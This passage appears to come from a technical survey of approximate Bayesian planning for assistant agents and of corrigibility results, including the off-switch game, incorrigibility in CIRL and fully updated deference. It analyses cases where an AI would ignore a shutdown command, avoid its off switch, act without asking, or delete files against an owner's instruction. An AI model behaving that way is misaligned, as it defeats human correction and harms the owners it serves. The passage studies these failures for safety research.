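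Here $Q_\theta(a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and then acting optimally with $\theta$ known. As *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains, the rule assumes that all uncertainty disappears after one step. (A POMDP is a partially observed Markov decision process.) The assistant therefore plans as if it will know $\theta$ tomorrow whatever it does today. It values waiting at 0.998 and asking at 0.898, so it waits. It learns nothing by waiting, so it repeats the same calculation every day and never asks.

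QMDP never underestimates the value of a situation, since knowing the truth can only help. In this case it estimates a value of 0.998 for a plan that earns 0. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) shows that planners of this kind never take an action whose only benefit is information, and are provably suboptimal whenever the information would add more reward than is lost in getting it.

### When the shortcuts become dangerous

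With an exact posterior, both planners leave the folder alone, so the owner misses a possible gain of 0.898 but keeps the records. This outcome changes if the approximate posterior gives B too little weight.

| Weight on B | Optimal planner | One-step planner | QMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 (exact) | ask | do nothing | wait |
| 0.0005 | ask | delete | wait |
| 0.00005 | delete | delete | wait |
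| 0 | delete | delete | delete or wait (tied) |

The optimal planner asks as long as the weight on B is above 0.0001, so it can underestimate B by a factor of almost 20 and still find out the truth. The one-step planner deletes the folder once the weight falls below 1/1001, about half the correct weight. Asking is useful partly because it protects the agent from its own inference errors, and a planner that cannot account for the value of asking loses that protection.

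QMDP looks robust in the table only because it overestimates the value of waiting. If the agent discounts later rewards by 1% per step, QMDP deletes the folder once the weight on B falls below about one in 100,000. Waiting may also make the agent less helpful. *MindZero* (2026) scores a helper by how much it speeds up a person's task, so guessing the goal late limits the benefit, though an early wrong guess can incur a large penalty.

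Either shortcut can also be dangerous when the posterior is exact. Suppose the assistant can gain 0.05 by adding the folder to tomorrow's clean-up, and the offer ends today. Tomorrow it must either delete the folder or lose 5 by withdrawing it. The one-step planner accepts because it counts only the immediate gain. QMDP also accepts, because it assumes the truth will be known by tomorrow and so values the offer at $0.05 + 0.998 - 0.002 \times 5 = 1.038$, which is more than its value for waiting. But no new information arrives by tomorrow, so both planners delete the folder, since deleting has an expected value of −1.002 and withdrawing has a value of −5. A planner that looked two steps ahead would value the offer at $0.05 - 1.002 = -0.952$, decline it and ask the owner.

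A planner with a longer horizon can make the same mistake with a commitment whose losses come just after that horizon. If the agent discounts by a factor of $\gamma$ per step and no reward or loss exceeds $R$ in size, ignoring everything after step $H$ changes the value of a plan by at most $\gamma^H R/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, keeping this error below 0.1 takes 104 steps if $R$ is 1 and 238 steps if $R$ is 1000. Larger stakes require only a moderately longer horizon, but the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the length of the horizon, so a planner cannot examine them all.

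### Searching a tree of possible futures

Monte Carlo tree search examines a sample of those futures. For an agent with uncertain beliefs, each simulation starts by drawing a hypothesis from the posterior. The search then chooses a sequence of actions, favoring those that did well in earlier simulations, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. After each action, it simulates an observation, such as the owner's answer, and follows the matching branch of the tree. When it reaches a new branch, it estimates the remaining value, often by quickly simulating the remaining steps, and updates the average values of the actions along the path. After the last simulation, the agent takes the action that looks best at the root.

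*Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* introduced a version called POMCP, which needs only a simulator of the problem, not explicit probabilities. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) introduced BAMCP for agents that are unsure how the world works. BAMCP draws a hypothesis only at the start of each simulation, because updating beliefs at every point in the tree would take too much computation. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains why this is valid. The search chooses actions without using the drawn hypothesis, so hypotheses reach each branch in proportion to how well they predict the observations leading there, as Bayes' rule requires. In the folder case, only simulations that drew B reach the branch where the owner says the records are irreplaceable.

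*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) notes that BAMCP converges to the Bayes-optimal policy in the limit of infinitely many simulations. A short search can miss B even if the posterior is exact, just as a short list of samples can. If the search tries deletion only 100 times, it will probably never draw B on those tries. Deletion then appears to be worth 1 and asking about 0.9, so the assistant deletes the folder. Being able to ask helps here too. Because asking is worth 0.898, a single B is enough to rule out deletion for up to about 9,800 tries, compared with about 1,000 when the assistant could not ask. By 9,800 tries, the chance of never drawing B is about 3 in a billion.

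POMCP has a further problem when observations are continuous. Lim, Becker and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* that the chance of simulating exactly the same observation twice is then zero, so each new branch contains only one simulated state. After that, the search plans as if it knew the true state, which is the mistake that QMDP makes. An assistant that receives free-text messages could have the same problem, because two simulated messages will rarely match word for word. The search would then treat even an uninformative message as if it revealed what the owner wants.

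Lim and colleagues compared several planners on standard problems, allowing each at most one second per decision. In Light Dark, where an agent must visit a well-lit area to learn its location, QMDP scored 3.3 and POMCP −14.9. Sparse-PFT, a tree search that keeps a weighted list of possible states at each branch, scored 58.9. In Laser Tag, where a robot chases another using laser sensors, QMDP scored −10.4 and Sparse-PFT −9.0. QMDP's shortfall varies greatly between tasks, so if an agent does well on a task where useful information arrives anyway, that is weak evidence that it will ask when it needs to.

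### Guarantees for approximate planners

Lim and colleagues also proved a general result about planning with lists of particles. They replace the original problem with one in which the agent's "state" is a list of $C$ weighted particles, and show that the two problems assign nearly the same value to each action if $C$ is large enough. The proof assumes that:

- no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size, so no total exceeds $V_{\max} = R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$
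- the problem ends within $D$ steps, and the agent has a finite set $A$ of actions
- no sequence of observations is more than $d_{\max}$ times as probable under any one sequence of states as it is on average.

The planner must also be able to simulate the problem and compute how probable each observation is. The sufficient number of particles is

$$C = \max\left\{\left(\frac{4V_{\max}d_{\max}}{\lambda}\right)^2,\; \frac{64V_{\max}^2}{\lambda^2}\left(D\log\frac{24|A|^{\frac{D+1}{D}}V_{\max}^2D}{\lambda^2}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)\right\}.$$

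With that many particles, a planner that expands the whole sampled tree estimates every value to within $\lambda/(1-\gamma)$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The formula does not depend directly on the number of states or observations, which makes the planner attractive for large problems.

The number of particles required depends heavily on the stakes, however. Suppose the assistant discounts by 0.9 per step, plans two steps ahead and needs to estimate each value to within 0.4, about half of what it gains by asking. The answer "irreplaceable" is certain under B but has a probability of only 0.002 overall, so $d_{\max}$ is 500. The formula then gives $2.5 \times 10^{17}$ particles. If the worst loss were 1 instead of 1000, it would give a million times fewer. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and Lim and colleagues found that a modest number of particles often works well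 in practice. But the bound requires too many particles to be used to certify the assistant.

Their guarantee for an agent that replans after every observation also requires an exact belief update between decisions. It therefore covers the approximation inside the planner but not an approximate posterior that the agent carries from one decision to the next. In their experiments, a separate particle filter updated the beliefs, with extra particles to make sure that likely states were present, but the states that matter most for safety may be unlikely.

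Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, proved a different kind of guarantee, for an agent that doesn't plan over its future beliefs at all. The agent knows its rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, but not how its actions change the state. At each step, it plans $H$ steps ahead as if its average model of the world were correct, and adds a bonus of $2H^2/(1+n)$ for each action, where $n$ counts its experience of that action in that state, including what the prior contributes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its expected reward over the next $H$ steps is within $\epsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal policy's on all but

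$$O\!\left(\frac{|S||A|H^6}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{|S||A|}{\delta}\right)$$

steps, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The result holds for beliefs in the form of Dirichlet distributions, which amount to counts of how often each action has led to each state.

Kolter and Ng compare their agent with the Bayes-optimal policy, and show that this policy may never find the best policy for the true world. That is the right comparison for extending a theorem about exact agents, but the bad steps their theorem permits are a serious problem. They could occur at any time, and in a world with traps, a single one may trap the agent. Rescaling the folder's rewards from between −1000 and 1 to between 0 and 1 also shrinks an error of 0.1 to about 0.0001, which multiplies the permitted number of bad steps by about a million.

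The bonus also makes the agent optimistic about actions it has rarely tried. On the rescaled range, deleting the folder is only 0.001 worse than doing nothing. With a horizon of two steps, the bonus for deletion is $8/(1+n)$, which outweighs that difference until the agent has experience equivalent to about 8,000 deletions. A method can therefore bring an agent close to Bayes-optimal behaviour on most steps and still make it try dangerous actions early.

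### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) solved an assistance game far larger than earlier ones, most of which had about ten possible goals or fewer. In the game, an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, but only the person can see the plan of the house. The world has 1,100 locations and ten types of block, which allow more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. An action earns 1 point if it brings the building closer to the plan and loses 1 if it takes the building further away.

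Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that improves a policy by trial and error without searching ahead. Early in training, the assistant had so little information about the goal that most of the blocks it placed were wrong, and it learned to build almost nothing. Even after they adjusted the reward and training, it built only 7% of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous because it might give the assistant a reason to stop the person from building.

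AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. A neural network takes the history and outputs a policy, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the goal and a prediction of the person's next action. A tree search uses these to simulate what would happen next, and training moves the policy towards the actions that the search selects. With the same simulated person as in the PPO tests, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

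The simulated person matters as much as the planner. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 sessions with five people and tested eight models of human play. Models trained only to maximize reward predicted people's actions badly and built much faster than people did. Imitation models predicted actions well but built too slowly. The best of them finished 41% of the house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80%. The best compromise, piKL, used an imitation model to guide a tree search and finished 75%. An assistant trained with piKL reduced that model's building actions from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to imitate a human expert reduced them only to 241.

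Sixteen people then built houses with different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of actions participants needed. It learned from corrections, removing similar blocks after a person removed one or two wrong ones.

These results are good evidence that uncertainty about a person's goal can produce a useful assistant at scale, but the method drops most of the assumptions behind the proofs. A trained network's prediction replaces the posterior, and nothing ensures that it obeys Bayes' rule. The network predicts each location separately, so it needs only 11,000 probabilities. These are enough to compute a move's expected score, because the score is a sum over locations, but they would not be enough if harm depended on a combination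 of blocks. One advantage is that the search averages the reward over the whole prediction, so it can account for a rare goal without having to sample it.

The assistant doesn't plan optimally either. The search runs 100 simulations per move in training and 20 in evaluation, and removing it in evaluation made almost no difference, so the finished assistant is in effect a trained policy. With its discount factor of 0.95, a loss of 1000 that arrives 135 steps later would count for less than 1 now, although an episode can last 1,500 steps. The search also rescales the values found so far so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. If it encountered a loss of 1000 in the folder case, the difference between asking and doing nothing would shrink from 0.898 to about 0.0009, leaving the search hardly able to distinguish them.

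Finally, the assistant learns the best response to one fixed model of a person, whereas in the optimal pair of policies for the cooperative game, the person also adapts to the assistant. None of these compromises did much visible harm in Minecraft, where a mistake lowers the score by one point and a player can usually undo it.

### Successors in 2026

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) addresses the choice between asking and acting. Its method, REVOIR, has a language model propose a small set of things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, works out the best action after each answer, and asks only if the expected improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. That is enough lookahead to ask in the folder case, provided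 the language model proposes B.

On a test of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an assistant that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, so more computation does not by itself lead an agent to value information correctly. When REVOIR takes account of corrections that a user might make afterwards, it often concludes that acting first is as good as asking. That makes sense for answering questions, but not for actions that a later correction can't undo, such as permanently deleting a folder.

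Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify games in which QMDP's assumption is correct because a single human action reveals the goal. Their example has two possible block shapes. The next block must go on the side for the first shape, but can go on the side or on top for the second. Suppose the robot gives the first shape probability $b$, and a person who wants that shape places a block on the side. A robot that ignores the person's wish to communicate raises the probability to at most $2b/(1+b)$. If $b$ is below one third, the result is below one half, and the robot completes the wrong shape. Placing the block on top would also lead to the wrong shape, so the person cannot correct the robot. If the robot instead expects people to choose informative actions, a block on the side can identify the first shape whatever the robot believed before. The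 method then plans optimally without searching over beliefs, but only in games where people's actions can separate the goals.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play the same game repeatedly and learn as they go. It gives the first provably efficient algorithms for this setting, and their average reward approaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best pair of policies would earn. It also proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. A guarantee of this form gives little protection against rare disasters. To apply it to the folder, we must add 1000 to every outcome's reward so that none is negative. Asking first would then score 1000.898 and deleting at once 998.998, so an assistant that deleted the folder every time would still earn 99.8% of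 the best possible score.

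## Checking whether the agent still defers to a human

The best-known safety result about Bayesian value learners concerns whether an agent will let a person switch it off. An agent with a fixed objective usually has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when an agent that is unsure of its objective would let a person switch it off.

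### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action that is worth $U$ to a human. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can act at once, which earns $U$, or switch itself off, which earns 0. It can also announce the action and wait, in which case the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

A rational human lets the robot go ahead exactly when $U \ge 0$, so waiting earns $\max(U,0)$. Whatever $U$ is, this is at least $U$ and at least 0. Taking the average over the robot's beliefs preserves both inequalities, which gives

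$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

Waiting is therefore never worse than the better of acting and switching off. The amount by which it is better is the deference margin:

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)],\; \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\big\}.$$

The first term is the expected harm the human would prevent, and it is smaller when the robot would otherwise act. The second is the expected benefit the human would allow, and it is smaller when the robot would otherwise switch itself off. If the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad, both terms are positive and waiting is strictly best. For the assistant with the folder of old files, asking is worth 0.998, deleting the folder −1.002 and doing nothing 0, so the margin over doing nothing is 0.998.

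This proof applies to any distribution the robot has over $U$, including an approximate posterior, because an inequality that holds for every value of $U$ also holds on average. The robot also doesn't have to learn correctly from the human's answer, because the answer takes effect without any further choice by the robot. As long as asking doesn't reduce utility and the human is rational, an approximate agent will either prefer to wait or be indifferent. When one of those conditions fails, the decision depends on the size of the margin, which approximation can change a lot.

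### How approximation shrinks the margin

Suppose the approximate posterior gives hypothesis B a weight $w$ below the break-even value of 1/1001. Deleting the folder then appears to be worth $1-1001w$ and asking $1-w$, before any penalty for asking, so the assistant expects to gain only $1000w$ by asking. At $w = 0.00001$ the gain is 0.01, and the assistant will not ask if the penalty is 0.02. It deletes the folder, which has a true expected value of −1.002, when asking would have had a true expected value of 0.978 after the penalty.

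The margin also determines how much human error the agent will put up with. Let $G = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$ and $L = \mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]$, and suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$ whatever $U$ is. Waiting is then worth $(1-\epsilon)G - \epsilon L$, and the robot waits only if

$$\epsilon < \frac{\min(G,L)}{G+L}.$$

| Weight on B | Expected gain from a free question to a rational owner | Owner's error rate at which the assistant stops asking | What it does instead |
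|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4% | nothing |
| 0.002 (exact) | 0.998 | 33% | nothing |
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 33% | deletes |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.99% | deletes |
| 0 | 0 | any | deletes |

An assistant that overestimates how likely B is by a factor of 100 may stop asking, but it then leaves the folder alone. If it instead underestimates how likely B is by a factor of 200 and thinks the owner answers wrongly 1% of the time, it deletes the folder even when asking has no downside.

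In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth uses a similar calculation to argue that uncertainty about preferences doesn't guarantee deference. Neth describes an assistant that can book an expensive hotel for a client or ask her first. It thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so it is 90% sure she would like it. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking has an expected value of 40.5 if she always answers correctly. If the assistant thinks there is more than about a 1.2% chance of a misleading answer, because of a bad connection, a lie or self-deception, it does better to book without asking. Neth adds that a similar example exists for any error rate above zero, since one can always make the assistant more confident that the client would like the hotel.

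Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already studied people who make mistakes. If the robot's belief about $U$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the human allows an action worth $U$ with probability $\pi(U)$, the margin is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$, which measures how strongly the human's decision depends on the action's value, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human knows something about $U$. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the overruling were random.

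A factorized variational fit tends to underestimate the variance in the first term. Suppose $U$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and the human allows the action with probability $1/(1+e^{-U})$. The margin is 0.21, so the robot asks. Now suppose $U$ is one of two reward weights with a posterior correlation of 0.95. The factorized fit reduces the standard deviation to 0.62 and the margin to −0.21, so the robot acts without asking, even though its best guess about the action and its model of the human are still correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in the extreme case, where the robot is certain of $U$, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

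Designers might respond by making the agent less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that the robot is most useful when its variance matches that of the true posterior. Extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, more steeply when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes how a robot that is too certain has little reason to defer to someone it knows to be irrational, while one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use.

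### Good's theorem and the agent's own updating

The off-switch result resembles a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. It states that free information never lowers the expected value of an agent that updates by Bayes' rule and then picks the best action. Let $e$ stand for the evidence the agent might see and $V_\theta(a)$ for the value of action $a$ under hypothesis $\theta$. Then

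$$\sum_e P(e)\max_a \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid e)V_\theta(a) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_e P(e)\sum_\theta P(\theta \mid e)V_\theta(a) \;=\; \max_a \sum_\theta P(\theta)V_\theta(a).$$

On the left, the agent sees the evidence first and can choose a different action for each piece of evidence. In the middle, it must use one action for all of them, which cannot be better. On the right is the value of choosing now. In the off-switch game, the evidence is the human's answer, which reveals whether $U$ is positive or negative. A robot that updated exactly on a rational human's answer would do what the human said anyway.

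This proof relies on exact updating in two places. The equality holds because the possible posteriors average to the current belief, and the expression on the left assumes that the probabilities the agent uses to choose its action are the correct ones for scoring the result. Skyrms (1990), in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that the agent must be certain it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. He also shows that a weaker condition is enough. The agent must trust its future beliefs, meaning that if it learned its future probability for some claim would be 0.3, it would now give that claim a probability of 0.3. An agent that knows its approximation is biased cannot meet this condition. Correct average beliefs aren't sufficient either, since an agent could move its belief in the wrong direction after each of two equally likely observations and still have the right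 average.

The folder gives a small case in which free information does harm. Return to the start, when the assistant gives B a probability of 0.01 and has seen nothing. Deleting is worth −9.01, so it does nothing and earns 0. Now let it watch the owner for free. If the owner throws away a file, the exact probability of B falls to 0.002, which is still high enough to rule out deletion. If the owner doesn't, the probability rises. An exact agent therefore leaves the folder alone in both cases and still earns 0. But suppose the assistant rounds any probability below 0.005 to zero. After seeing the owner throw away a file, it deletes the folder. Watching is then worth

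$$0.99 \times 0.9 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 0.18 \times 1000 = -0.909.$$

An assistant that doesn't foresee its own rounding expects to update exactly, so it values the observation at 0 and sees no reason to avoid it. If it foresees the rounded belief but treats it as correct, it values the observation at about 0.893 and prefers to look. Only an assistant that recognizes the rounding as an error prefers not to look.

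Neth argues that capable agents will expect to make errors of this kind. Exact updating is intractable, and any physical system can malfunction, so an agent that understands itself will assign some probability to updating wrongly. Any nonzero probability makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation, and the folder is one such situation. If the assistant expects to round with probability $r$, watching is worth $-0.909r$, which is negative for every $r$ above zero.

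But that calculation depends on the observation being useless to an exact agent. Once the probability of B falls to 0.002, another day of watching is worth 0.538 to an assistant that updates correctly. Even if a failed update would make it delete the folder regardless, it should watch if the chance of failure is below about 35%. Neth's argument therefore rules out a guarantee for every situation, but an agent with a small error rate can still value the information that matters most to its decisions.

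Neth also distinguishes between learning a person's answer and deferring to it. In the hotel example with a 2% error rate, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while hearing the client's answer and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because the assistant would book regardless of her answer. The assistant also disregards the owner's answer about the folder if the approximate posterior gives B a weight of 0.00001. Suppose the owner says to keep the folder, and the assistant thinks such answers are wrong 1% of the time. An exact update from that weight raises the probability of B to 0.00099, just below break-even, so the assistant deletes the folder against the owner's instructions. If the weight were the correct 0.002, the same answer would raise the probability to 0.17. It is therefore safer for the owner's answer to take effect automatically than for the assistant to treat it only as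 evidence.

Making the planner cautious doesn't restore the agent's incentive to ask. Neth notes that decision rules that give extra weight to the worst outcomes can also lead an agent to avoid information. A robot that plans for the worst hypothesis on its list, as the cautious robot in Lavaland did, will not ask about the folder, because under hypothesis B asking earns −0.1 and doing nothing earns 0. It keeps the records safe as long as B is on the list, but it never finds out whether it could have deleted them.

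### When the agent knows something the human doesn't

In the original game the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side see only part of the situation. In their main example, an assistant writes code to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The code is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it earns 0:

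| User's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, which earns 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs the old-version code without asking and asks only about the new-version code, the average rises to 1.75. This is the highest average the pair can achieve, so the optimal assistant sometimes bypasses the switch even when the user is perfectly rational.

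Garber and colleagues proved that always deferring remains optimal if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, or if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed. Partial improvements in what the human knows or the assistant can communicate can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, letting the user see the full version number instead of just its first digit made the optimal assistant ask less often. Giving the assistant a limited channel for messages can have the same effect. This happens because the user can infer something about what the assistant has seen from the fact that it asks, and new information changes which message is most useful.

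In these examples, bypassing the user gives both sides a higher payoff, so it is a problem only if the payoff leaves out something the user cares about. Garber and colleagues restrict their results to optimal pairs of policies and don't claim to cover algorithms that fail to find them. When an approximate agent bypasses the user, it relies on its own estimate of the risk, and if that estimate is wrong, the user never gets the chance to correct it.

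### Repeated play and questions that cost something

The game lasts for one round, so a robot that is switched off loses only the action it proposed. Suppose instead that the robot has 100 rounds and two possible jobs, one worth −1 per round and the other +1, and doesn't know which is which. It proposes the bad job, and the owner tells it to switch off. Its best plan is now to ignore the command and propose the other job, because 99 rounds remain. Giving the owner a third reply, "don't do that, but stay on", removes this incentive, because a rational owner would then order a shutdown only if no remaining job were worth doing.

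Longer interactions also make the assumption of a rational human less plausible. People find it hard to judge a plan with many steps, so their error rate is likely to rise with plan length, and a robot that accounts for this has more reason to overrule them. Breaking the plan into small steps makes each answer more reliable but requires many more questions. If a clean-up covers 1,000 folders and each question reduces utility by 0.02, asking about every folder reduces it by 20. An assistant using exact inference would skip the question for any folder where the probability of a disaster was below 0.00002.

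Even an exact agent will therefore sometimes act without permission, and it uses its posterior to decide when. An approximate agent that underestimates the risk of rare disasters will fail to ask permission in some cases where it should. Failures of the first kind, where the robot stays on after a shutdown command, are milder in this example because the robot still drops the job that the owner rejected.

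### When every remaining hypothesis is wrong

The off-switch theorem gives an agent no incentive to wait if the agent rules out the possibility that it is wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples using cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In these games, a parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action earns $2-52\theta$ and a safe one earns 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the robot believe that the risky action earns $2+52\theta$. The faulty robot then expects the risky action to earn 2 or 54, both more than 1, so no instruction or evidence about $\theta$ can change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, the human loses 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5, more than the human can make up in the other cases.

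Adding an off switch that the robot can choose to ignore does not help, because the faulty robot ignores it. Hard-coding the robot to obey does help. The human orders the safe action and then a shutdown, which earns 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. Carey then lets the robot avoid the state in which the switch works, and considers four versions of its rewards:

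- With no reward for shutting down, the faulty robot avoids the switch.
- With a large reward for shutting down, both the working and the faulty robot shut themselves down, and the human gains nothing.
- With a reward equal to what the robot would have earned by continuing, the faulty robot accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch costs it a little.
- With the same reward but a small benefit from avoiding the switch, for instance because the robot can reuse the switch's parts, the faulty robot avoids it.

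Carey's robot goes wrong because of a programming error, but he argues that designers will also need many heuristics and approximations, any of which could prevent the agent from learning something important. An assistant whose approximate posterior has dropped B has much the same problem as the faulty robot, since deleting the folder is the better choice under every hypothesis it has left. The main difference is that a sampler may find B again on its next run, while a sign error stays until somebody fixes it.

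Carey considers a method that Milli and colleagues proposed for catching such errors. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, checks whether its model predicts those orders well, and defers permanently if the model doesn't. But a robot that cannot distinguish shutting down from some other action could predict every order perfectly, by its own description of the actions, and still never shut down.

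Carey recommends putting the shutdown function in a small module that engineers can verify separately. The module should be able to override the rest of the system, and the agent should have a slight incentive to keep it and no incentive to remove or avoid it. He thinks it is feasible to describe such a system within the cooperative game but does not construct one. This design is attractive for an approximate agent because the override doesn't use the posterior. But the agent's incentives towards the module still depend on its beliefs, so engineers would also have to limit the agent's ability to interfere with it.

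A related dispute is about what happens once the agent has learned all it can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange about it between him and Stuart Russell, who helped create the off-switch game.

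Russell replied that an agent with a broad prior would move gradually towards the truth and act cautiously on the way. It could become certain of a terrible objective only if its designers had given every better one zero probability. He added that an agent whose final objective was 0.1% off would probably still do far better for people than they could unaided. Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops deferring once it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain, and that it can foresee that point and protect itself in advance. In his view, any learning rule that people currently know how to write down would end up far from human values. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* concludes that they disagree mainly about whether the agent could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

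Approximation weakens Russell's side of this argument. He assumes that no reasonable designer would write a prior that excludes the truth, but a particle filter or a variational fit can unintentionally exclude it later. An agent can also be nearly right about which hypotheses are probable without being nearly right about value, as the folder case shows.

### Rewarding deference directly

Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes a different approach, in which the agent defers because waiting itself earns a reward. (An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down.) The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five components, $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$:

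1. Deference: +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting or switching off without it.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: a penalty for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved, compared with doing nothing.
5. The task itself, with a value between $-B$ and $B$.

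The weights decrease from the first component to the fifth, with gaps large enough that no gain on the task can outweigh a failure of deference, truthfulness or caution. For example, $\alpha_1$ must exceed $\alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game every optimal policy waits for approval whenever it can.

This removes the problem with the folder, because an assistant that has dropped B still earns more by waiting. The agent's posterior still affects the second and fourth components, but these compare expected values between 0 and 1, so if each belief they use has a total variation error of $\delta$, each component changes by at most $2\delta$. The drawback is that the agent asks before every action, including thousands of harmless ones that a value learner would take without asking. It also follows the human's decision even when that decision is bad.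 Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can make people worse off on average, and his guarantee of a net benefit assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever the evidence available to them favours doing so.

A second theorem covers components that the agent has learned imperfectly. It assumes that the learned total score is within $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ of the true one for every possible history, and that the agent's policy is within $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ of the best. Let $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ be the safety margins that the gaps between the weights provide for deference, truthfulness and caution. In one round,

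$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1}+\frac{1}{\Delta_2}+\frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}),$$

where failure means acting or switching off without approval, lying, or incurring a caution penalty. The idea is that each failure costs the agent at least the corresponding margin, so a policy that is close to the best cannot fail often. If every margin is 1 and both errors are 0.001, the probability of failure is at most 1.5%.

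Establishing the error bound is the hard part. Nayebi's abstract describes components learned to a given mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a bound on the largest error over all histories. Training usually controls only the average error, so a designer would need another way to bound the worst case.

The version for many rounds is much weaker. With a discount factor $\gamma$ and $T$ rounds, the bound becomes

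$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \left(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + \frac{4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}}{1-\gamma}\right)\sum_{j=1}^{3}\frac{1}{\Delta_j-\varepsilon_0}\;\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{-t}, \qquad \varepsilon_0 = \frac{2B_{\max}\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_{\max} = \alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5$. The theorem assumes that every $\Delta_j$ is larger than $\varepsilon_0$, so that nothing the agent could gain later is worth a failure now. This is a severe restriction. If $m$ is the smallest of the three margins, Nayebi's definitions make $\alpha_2$, $\alpha_3$ and $\alpha_4$ at least $m$ and $\alpha_1$ at least $2m$. $B_{\max}$ is therefore more than $5m$, and the assumption can hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/11. A reward one step away would have to count for less than a tenth of an immediate one.

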